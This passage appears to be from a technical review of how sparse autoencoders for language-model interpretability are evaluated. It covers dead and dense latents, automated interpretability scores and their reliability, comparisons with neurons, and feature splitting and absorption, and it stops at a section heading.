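An SAE with 16,384 latents has an L0 of 50 if every latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens. It also has an L0 of 50 if 100 latents fire on 40% of tokens, 10,000 fire on 0.1%, and the other 6,284 never fire. Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires on a chosen sample of text, and dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%.

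Deleting a latent that truly never fires would not change any score in the previous section. Such latents waste training compute and make an SAE look wider than it is. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

### How the sample changes the counts

If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never fires in $N$ tokens is:

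$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of 1 million tokens, but only a 0.005% chance in a sample of 10 million. An SAE with a million such latents would appear to have about 370,000 dead latents in the smaller sample and about 45 in the larger one.

In real text, firings cluster, which makes rare latents easier to miss. A latent for an obscure chess opening might fire ten times in one document and then not again for 10 million tokens. It still averages one firing per million tokens, but the chance of missing it in a sample of 10 million tokens is now about 37%.

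Some papers use a different threshold from Gao and colleagues' 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, checks 1 million samples. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses 1,000 training steps, which would be 131 million tokens at the batch size Gao and colleagues mostly used, but 4 million at the one used for Gemma Scope 2.

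Dense latents fire so often that chance hardly affects the number of latents counted as dense, but the type of text does. A latent that fires on half of the tokens in computer code, and on no other tokens, has a frequency of 15% in a sample that is 30% code and 5% in a sample that is 10% code. The number also depends on the cutoff. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports spikes in the number of dense latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B with cutoffs of 5% and 10%, but not with 20% or 30%.

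### The firing-frequency histogram

A histogram of firing frequencies shows more than the number of dead or dense latents. It groups latents by how often they fire, on a logarithmic scale. That scale can't show a frequency of zero, so dead latents need a separate count.

For their own SAEs, Gao and colleagues found that the distribution of firing frequencies had a single, roughly bell-shaped peak. The peak moved toward lower frequencies as the SAEs became wider, as expected with $k$ fixed. With 32 of 131,072 latents active on each token, the average latent fires once per 4,096 tokens. With 32 of 16 million, it fires about once per 500,000, so many latents could fire rarely enough to look dead in a small sample.

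Some histograms have a second peak on the far left. Anthropic found one in very wide SAEs (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). Most of the latents in those SAEs were in this "ultralow density cluster". They fired very rarely and had no obvious meaning. Anthropic suspects that the L1 penalty suppressed them before they learned a useful direction.

### Why latents die

Training adjusts a latent's encoder weights only through the tokens on which the latent fires. Once the latent stops firing altogether, it receives no gradient, so training cannot directly revive it.

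Many latents can be dead before training even starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to activations whose average is far from zero. They split a latent's raw score into a constant part, which depends on the mean activation $\mu$, and a part that varies with the token:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

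Suppose one entry of the activation is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large entry starts with a score near −10. The other entries rarely raise the score enough to make it positive, so the latent almost never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 fires on almost every token. This constant offset differs from the massive activations in the previous section, which occur at only a few positions in the text.

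Simon and colleagues measure the offset by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, the size of the mean relative to the variation between tokens. For an untrained SAE with ReLU, they derive the expected share of dead latents:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $N$ is the number of sampled tokens. With 100,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.26, and the formula gives 0.001% dead latents at $\gamma$ = 1, 20% at $\gamma$ = 5 and 39% at $\gamma$ = 15. With 10 million tokens, the share of dead latents at $\gamma$ = 5 falls to 15% for the same SAE.

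TopK increases the share of latents that never fire because a latent must also rank among the $k$ highest. For 8,192 latents with $k$ = 64, a similar formula predicts that 98% never fire at $\gamma$ = 15. Simon and colleagues measured the same percentage in an untrained SAE for AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with a $\gamma$ of about 15. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never reached the top $k$.

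Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but most latents remained dead for many protein and vision models.

### Remedies

One common precaution against latents that never fire is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then responds at first to activations that point in its own decoder direction, which are the ones it can help reconstruct. Training then updates the two matrices independently. *Llama Scope*, Gao and colleagues, and McDougall and colleagues all use this method.

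Gao and colleagues combine it with an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that gives dead latents a gradient. If the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE returns (3, 3), the remaining error is (0, 1). AuxK trains up to 512 of the dead latents to reconstruct that error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $e$ is the error and $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of it. This adds about 10% to the computation. Without either remedy, up to 90% of the latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests.

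*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a similar improvement for SAEs trained on Gemini text embeddings, which represent whole passages rather than single tokens. With 9,216 latents and $k$ = 64, an auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. The figure of 38 comes from three runs and has a 95% margin of 116, so it is very uncertain. Raising $k$ to 256 without the auxiliary loss also reduced the share of dead latents, from 29% to 4%.

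Anthropic found that ghost grads, an older method related to AuxK, were a big improvement for one-layer models, but saw little difference in early tests on larger ones. Resampling is a more direct method that periodically gives dead latents new weights, pointing them towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. *Llama Scope* instead starts training with thousands of active latents per token and reduces the number to $k$ over the first 10% of training. When $k$ was fixed from the start, some latents did not fire until halfway through training.

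These methods do not always overcome a large offset. In the worst cases that Simon and colleagues studied, AuxK left at least 75% of latents dead. AuxK helps latents that narrowly miss the top $k$, but latents whose scores are always negative recover only as the SAE's bias learns the mean activation, which can take too long. Subtracting the mean before training avoids the problem. For AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of dead latents in the untrained SAE from 98% to under 5%.

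### Reported rates and what they leave out

Makers of public suites often describe dead latents without giving a rate. Gao and colleagues' figure of 7% applies only to their unreleased GPT-4 SAE. For their TopK SAEs more generally, they say only that AuxK eliminates "almost all" dead latents by the end of training. *Llama Scope* calls dead latents "rarely an issue" and gives this as the reason for not using an auxiliary loss. McDougall and colleagues' evaluation of Gemma Scope 2 includes firing-frequency histograms from about 51 million tokens but no dead-latent rate. These descriptions, like the Qwen Team's "negligible", are too vague to use for ranking the suites.

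Even a dead-latent rate of exactly zero would be weak evidence of quality, because latents can fire without having learned anything. By Simon and colleagues' formula, an untrained ReLU SAE has almost no dead latents when $\gamma$ is 1 or less, as it is for GPT-2.

A trained SAE can have the same problem. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda found the ultralow-density cluster but no truly dead latents. The latents in the cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, so they responded to much the same thing, and Nanda could not find a clear meaning for it. *SynthSAEBench* found that many latents classed as dead at low L0 still fired occasionally. A larger sample would have lowered the dead count without making those latents more useful.

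Other scores can also leave out dead latents. Automated interpretability tests, for example, need passages on which a latent fires, so they can't score dead ones. If half of an SAE's latents are dead and the rest have an average score of 0.85, it will rank above an SAE of the same width with no dead latents and an average of 0.80, even though it has half as many usable latents.

### Penalising dense latents

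Dense latents are a concern because people often cannot tell what they represent, and an SAE can have many of them and still reconstruct well. In 2024, Anthropic tried replacing the L1 penalty with one that does not shrink large activations. The new SAEs scored better on loss recovered at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to many more high-frequency latents, some firing on over 10% of tokens, and could not fix it. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites similar latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs as a reason for keeping the older L1 design.

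An ordinary L0 penalty does little to prevent latents from firing too often. The penalty is the same whether one latent fires on 40% of tokens or 400 latents fire on 0.1% each. Gemma Scope 2's main penalty has the same limitation, because it depends on how far the number of active latents is from a target, regardless of which ones are active.

The additional penalty depends on how often each latent fires in the training batch. Its aggressive version removed every latent with a firing frequency above 10%. The penalty relies on the same approximate gradient as the JumpReLU thresholds. McDougall and colleagues found that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable in automated tests on Gemma 3 1B. This partly supports the penalty, but a latent that is hard to describe can still represent something the model uses.

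### Are dense latents real signals?

Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents in GPT-2 small were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier in the text. Another dense latent responded to repetition. But some dense latents were paired with a latent that had almost exactly the opposite decoder direction, and the less frequent latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspected an "optimization failure", in which the less frequent latent cancels unwanted activations of the denser one.

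Sun and colleagues offer another explanation for the pairs. A latent's activation value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. If the quantity ranges from −5 to 5, one latent can cover the positive values and the other the negative ones, and each might fire on about half of all tokens. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a nearly opposite partner. A related workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that most dense latents have a partner with which they never fire at the same time. That finding is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' explanation, because a latent can cancel another only when both are active.

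Sun and colleagues tested whether the training method creates dense latents. They removed all the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore depend on something in the activations. But the experiment used only the model's last layer, where dense latents are more common than in the middle layers.

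Sun and colleagues also identified what some of the latents do:

- Position: some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text.
- Word type: some early-layer latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- Next letter: 21 latents in the last layer, a fifth of its dense latents, raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter.
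- Confidence: removing the direction of one last-layer pair made the model's predictions less spread out. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the rescaling step that normally follows, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence.

The evidence for context latents is more tentative. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other while the model continued a text, then asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It answered "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may track the current topic, whatever it is, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out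 a general meaning that is hard to describe.

They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the real signals may not correspond to single latents. The workshop paper found that dense latents from different training runs span the same set of directions, but the individual latents differ. A description of one dense latent may therefore depend partly on the random seed.

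In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic reported similarly mixed results for a transcoder with 30 million latents. It found plausible meanings for six of the ten densest latents, many of them related to grammar or punctuation, but saw no evidence of opposite pairs. Anthropic points out that transcoders solve a different problem from SAEs, so the absence of such evidence does not contradict the findings on pairs.

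Sun and colleagues argue that their results challenge efforts to remove dense latents with penalties. Gemma Scope 2, which shares a contributor with their paper, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, used such a penalty a few months later. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post that proposed an earlier version of the penalty, raised a similar objection: if the model uses some directions on most tokens, forcing the SAE to split them into rarer latents could make it less faithful to the model while improving its interpretability scores. If each latent could fire on at most 10% of tokens, an SAE would need at least ten latents to represent a signal that is present on every token.

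## Automated interpretability scores

An SAE can reconstruct activations well, and all its latents can fire at reasonable rates, even if none of them responds to anything a person could name. One way to check is to read the passages on which each latent fires, but at five minutes per latent, a 16k-wide SAE would take one person more than 1,300 hours. Automated interpretability uses a language model instead. The model writes a short description of a latent. A judge, which is either another language model or the same one with a new prompt, then uses the description to predict where the latent fires. More accurate predictions give a higher score.

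Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for neurons, the individual units inside a language model's MLPs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAEs and made it much cheaper. Their open-source version, developed at EleutherAI, has four steps:

1. Run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent fires.
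2. Choose 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fires, mark the firing tokens and list their activation values.
3. Ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the judge the description and a fresh set of passages, and compare its predictions with the recorded activations.

The passages chosen in the second step affect the description. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fired most strongly on buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A description based only on the passages with the strongest activations left out its weaker activations on "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the judge classified 74% of test passages correctly. When the description was based on passages from the full range of activation strengths, the judge classified 93% correctly. But for a latent about food and leftovers, the varied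 sample produced a vague description involving prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 54%, compared with 89% for the description based on the strongest activations.

The skill of whoever writes the descriptions seems to matter less, at least above a certain level. Descriptions by people, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all had a median accuracy of about 0.75, while those by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 0.70.

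### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

The fourth step has three common versions. Suppose a latent fires on lighthouses, and one test passage is "The old lighthouse keeper slept".

Paulo and colleagues introduced the detection and fuzzing tests. In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on them. For a latent that fires on lighthouses, the judge should accept a mark on "lighthouse" and reject one on "slept".

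Simulation is the original OpenAI method. The judge predicts an activation value for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. If the real values for the five words are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the judge predicts 0, 5, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.81. The judge located the main activation but wrongly predicted one on "old" and missed the one on "keeper".

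| Score | What the judge predicts | Score for an uninformative description | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the latent fires in the passage | 0.5, if half the passages make it fire | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the ones that fire | 0.5, if half the passages have correct marks | $676 |
| Simulation | The activation value of every token | 0 | $3,600 or more |

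The costs are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for 100 test passages per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

A latent can do well on one test and badly on another. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent for verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge can recognise that a marked "is needed" fits the description, but many passages contain such a verb, so the description is little help in deciding which passages make the latent fire. Another latent, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise the addresses but not predict which parts would make the latent fire.

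Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores, while the correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing correlated best with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

### SAEBench's test and its floor

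Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection. For each SAE, they sample 1,000 latents that are not dead and collect activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, in sequences of 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini writes the descriptions and acts as the judge. Each latent's test set has 14 sequences: ten chosen at random, two with the highest activations, and two sampled with probability proportional to their activation.

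The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over the latents. For a single latent, the definition in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) amounts to:

$$\text{score} = \frac{h + r}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test sequences, $h$ is the number of firing sequences the judge identifies, and $r$ is the number of non-firing sequences it rejects.

Most latents are rare, so they usually do not fire on any of the ten random sequences. A judge that ignores the description and always answers "no" is then right on 10 of the 14 sequences and scores 0.71. The floor for a useless description is therefore much higher than the 0.5 of a balanced test, in which half the passages make the latent fire:

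| Judge's performance | Correct out of 14 | SAEBench score | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Finds one of the four firing sequences, with no false alarms | 11 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Finds two of the four, with no false alarms | 12 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Finds all four, with one false alarm | 13 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

A SAEBench score of 0.80 is only 30% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. An SAE could get that score with perfect descriptions for 300 of the 1,000 latents and useless ones for the other 700. SAEBench scores are also not directly comparable with those of Paulo and colleagues, who used 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages per latent.

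Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally scored higher, both in their own set and in Gemma Scope. The test is less useful for comparing designs. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier studies struggled to find statistically significant differences with this kind of score, although Anthropic found that most newer designs beat the standard ReLU SAE.

### How much the score depends on the set-up

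Another reason to be careful with scores from different papers is that they depend on how the text was selected. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that used simulation, reports much lower scores on randomly selected text than on a mix of random and strongly activating text, though SAE latents beat the alternatives on both. Most of SAEBench's firing sequences also contain strong activations, so its score depends little on whether a description covers weak ones.

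van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far such choices change the results. They scored latents from Pythia-160M and another open model, Apertus-8B, while changing one thing at a time: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description, or the wording of the description. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

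$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{within}$ is the variance in a single latent's score when the set-up changes. An ICC of 1 means each latent's score stays the same across set-ups, and van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

Detection was the most stable score overall. Its ICC was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus when only the wording changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 with new examples drawn from the same text. Between draws, the ten highest-scoring latents overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing had an ICC below 0.3 even when only the wording changed. This seems inconsistent with its good agreement with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different models and judges.

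These results cast more doubt on scores for single latents than on averages for whole SAEs. The ICC can be low because the latents have similar true scores, which makes its numerator small. Random errors in individual scores tend to cancel out when averaged. If a new draw typically moved a latent's score by 0.2, it would typically move the average of 1,000 latents by about 0.006.

However, a different text collection or description writer can shift all the scores in the same direction, and averaging does not remove this shift. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, the choice of text accounted for 50% of the variance in Apertus's detection scores, while the SAE design accounted for 11%. It is therefore reasonable to compare two SAEs' average scores from the same set-up, but not to compare averages from different papers or to pick out the "most interpretable" latents from a single run.

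### Descriptions that are too broad

Even a stable score can overstate a description's accuracy, because random passages make the test easy. Suppose a latent fires only on lighthouses but its description is "buildings near the sea". If one sequence in 1,000 mentions such a building, there is only about a 1% chance that any of SAEBench's ten random sequences does. The judge can accept the four lighthouse passages, reject the other ten and get a perfect score, even though the description also covers harbours, piers and beach huts, on which the latent doesn't fire.

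Paulo and colleagues point out the same problem for words whose meaning depends on context. A latent might fire on "bank" only when it means the side of a river. Random passages rarely contain the word, so the test cannot distinguish this latent from one that fires on every "bank". They suggest testing descriptions on passages that activate similar latents, which would give the judge harder cases to reject.

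Some latents are also easier to describe by their effects than by the text they fire on. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next. That pattern is complicated to describe, and the latent's detection score was only 0.6.

Intervention scoring is designed for latents that are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. The method strengthens a latent while the model generates text, then measures how much more likely a judge considers the description after reading that text than after reading the model's normal output. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A low detection score can therefore mean either that a latent is meaningless or that its description covers its inputs when it should cover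 its effect on the output.

### Latents that miss text matching their description

The opposite error is just as hard to detect with random passages. If the lighthouse latent fires on only half of all lighthouse passages, a description that simply mentions lighthouses can still get a perfect score, because the test set includes passages on which the latent fires but almost none of the lighthouse passages it misses.

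*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test for these misses. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires on text similar to the text that normally activates it. The test collects the ten short passages that activate the latent most strongly and five more sampled in proportion to activation. GPT-4.1 mini then writes ten new passages like these, and the sensitivity score is the share of the new passages on which the latent fires.

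The method does not use a description. With one, a low score could mean either that the latent fails to activate on relevant text or that the description is inaccurate. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues first applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a million latents and an L0 of 107. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) on at most a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24, partly because the interpretability score is noisy. When Tian and colleagues looked at latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability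 scores, most seemed interpretable.

Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 of the passages that failed to activate a latent with the real ones, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's usual text, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The sample is small and includes only latents with high interpretability scores, but it suggests that most of the failures came from the latents rather than from poor imitations.

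In Gemma Scope, wider SAEs had higher interpretability scores but lower sensitivity, which averaged 0.92 to 0.94 at 65k latents and 0.85 to 0.87 at a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in sensitivity in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to scale better. The activations of a wider SAE's latents may therefore be easier to describe, but the latents may also miss more of the text that fits the description. Feature absorption is one possible cause.

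The averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues tested only those that fired often enough to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and that still fired on at least 90% of those examples when each was cut to about 21 tokens. These criteria excluded 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65k and 79% at a width of one million, so the results provide little evidence about latents that fire rarely or depend on long passages.

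### SAEs trained on random models

A more basic objection is that SAEs can score highly even when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output.

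They also needed a comparison in which the SAE should find no interpretable features. They kept the trained model but replaced the input vector at every position with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE on fuzzing, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

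A random network can produce describable latents because it still treats the same word in the same way. Suppose an input vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions $d_i$ with strengths $z_i$. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives a sum of equally few directions:

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,d_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

If the word "small" has its own direction at the input, it will have a different but equally consistent direction after a random layer. An SAE can learn that direction, and the resulting latent is easy to describe. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues' experiments with toy data suggest that random layers preserve this structure and may strengthen it.

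In a random version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent's three strongest examples all had "small" as the active word. Its description covered size adjectives in general, which is too broad but could still score well when tested against random passages.

To tell such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

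Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that fires equally on 16 different tokens has an entropy of 4. In the trained models, entropy generally rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise this way. The trained models also had some latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, which are better candidates for learned concepts than latents that fire only on a single word.

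Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from them.

#### SAEBench's reply

Karvonen and colleagues examined this objection with the two sets of Pythia-1B SAEs whose KL-divergence scores they had compared, one for the trained model and one for the random version. All were 16k-wide TopK SAEs for layer 10, trained on 100 million tokens. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on the detection test than those for the random version. Both sets scored well above single entries of the residual stream, a baseline Karvonen and colleagues call notably weak.

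The difference was much larger on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. On these tests, the SAEs for the random model performed about as well as using the residual stream directly, or worse.

Some of the probing gap comes from the language models rather than the SAEs. A classifier with access to the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the random model's SAEs had less information available. Even so, the probing result is good evidence against any claim that SAE benchmarks in general cannot distinguish trained models from random ones.

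The difference that Karvonen and colleagues found between trained and random models is only a weak defence of the interpretability score. They suggest that using detection instead of fuzzing may partly explain the difference, but Heap and colleagues also report similar detection scores for trained and random models. The score is best treated as a test of whether latents have simple descriptions. Other tests are needed to show whether those descriptions match anything the model has learned.

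### Latents compared with neurons

Another way to judge the scores is to apply the same procedure to the model's own neurons, which require no SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope latents scored significantly higher than MLP neurons, PCA components and entries of the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues had found a similar gap on their balanced tests:

| Units described | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
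|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131k latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16k latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE with 262k latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For this comparison, a neuron counted as firing only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. With a limit of 256, the neuron scores were slightly lower.

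More recent models give similar results under this procedure. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons from an ordinary model scored 0.565 on a balanced detection test. Neurons from a much wider model scored 0.667, and those from an equally wide model in which only a few neurons could be active scored 0.866. Sparse activation therefore seems to matter more for this score than the number of neurons.

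#### The case for neurons

Several studies from late 2026 are much more favourable to ordinary neurons. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values of the same neuron count separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

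A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions more directly. The researchers had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge could tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

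*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

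#### Whether the results are comparable

These figures are not directly comparable with the SAEBench scores. Goodfire's 95% comes from agents that could experiment on each neuron, while SAEBench uses a single description by GPT-4o mini. The language models also differ, and without the proportion of test passages on which the neuron fires, it is unclear what accuracy guessing would achieve. Both tests share one weakness, which is that the judge can easily reject the random text used as the alternative.

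The studies also count different activations. An SAE sets most of its latents to exactly zero, but a neuron in these models is non-zero on almost every token, so researchers have to choose when a neuron counts as firing. Tigges and colleagues focus on roughly the highest and lowest 3% of each neuron's activations and find that stronger activations are easier to describe. This choice cannot explain the whole difference, because Paulo and colleagues also ignore weak activations and still find low scores for neurons.

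Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure comes from a different test, which measures a neuron's effects on the output. The "John" neuron could pass it and still do badly on detection, because its inputs are so varied. Among the SAE scores, the closest equivalent is intervention scoring, which also measures effects on the output.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing how a model produces an answer, but a small set of neurons is not necessarily easy to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

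Karvonen and colleagues' finding that SAE latents do better than neurons therefore holds for their own procedure, which uses little compute to produce short descriptions of when a unit fires. The newer work is good evidence that such descriptions understate how interpretable neurons are, but not that neurons are as easy to describe as latents. Testing that would require the same agents to describe neurons and SAE latents from the same model, with the same rule for what counts as firing and the same test passages.

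## Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature absorption may explain some of the misses that Tian and colleagues measured, in which latents failed to fire on text similar to the examples that usually activate them. Feature splitting and feature hedging also produce latents that do not correspond to single concepts, but they have different causes, and reducing one problem can make another worse.

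### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as one direction and "snake" as another. An ideal SAE has one latent for each direction. Only the first latent fires on "sofa", while both fire on "snake".

In feature splitting, one general latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specific latents in a wider SAE. A "starts with S" latent might split into one for capital S and one for lowercase s. The lowercase latent then fires on "snake", as expected. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) do not consider this kind of splitting necessarily a problem, because the pieces are easy to find and together cover the concept. But a punctuation latent can also split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and the lost general category may be the one that affects the language model's behavior (*Attribution-Guided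 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

In feature absorption, a "starts with S" latent fires on "sofa", "sand" and most other S-words, but not on "snake". Only the "snake" latent fires on that word, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction is still correct, but anyone who uses the general latent to find S-words will miss "snake". The examples on which the general latent fires most strongly don't show this exception.

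Feature hedging happens when the SAE is too narrow to have a "snake" latent. The direction of the "starts with S" latent then tilts towards "snake", so the latent adds a trace of "snake" to the reconstruction of "sofa" and too little to the reconstruction of "snake". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso introduced the term in *Feature Hedging* (2025).

| Problem | What fires on "snake" | Main cause | In a wider SAE |
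|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The latent for lowercase s | Extra latents allow narrower concepts | More common |
| Absorption | Only the "snake" latent | Pressure for sparsity | Worse |
| Hedging | A "starts with S" latent with some "snake" mixed in | Pressure for low reconstruction error | Milder |

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

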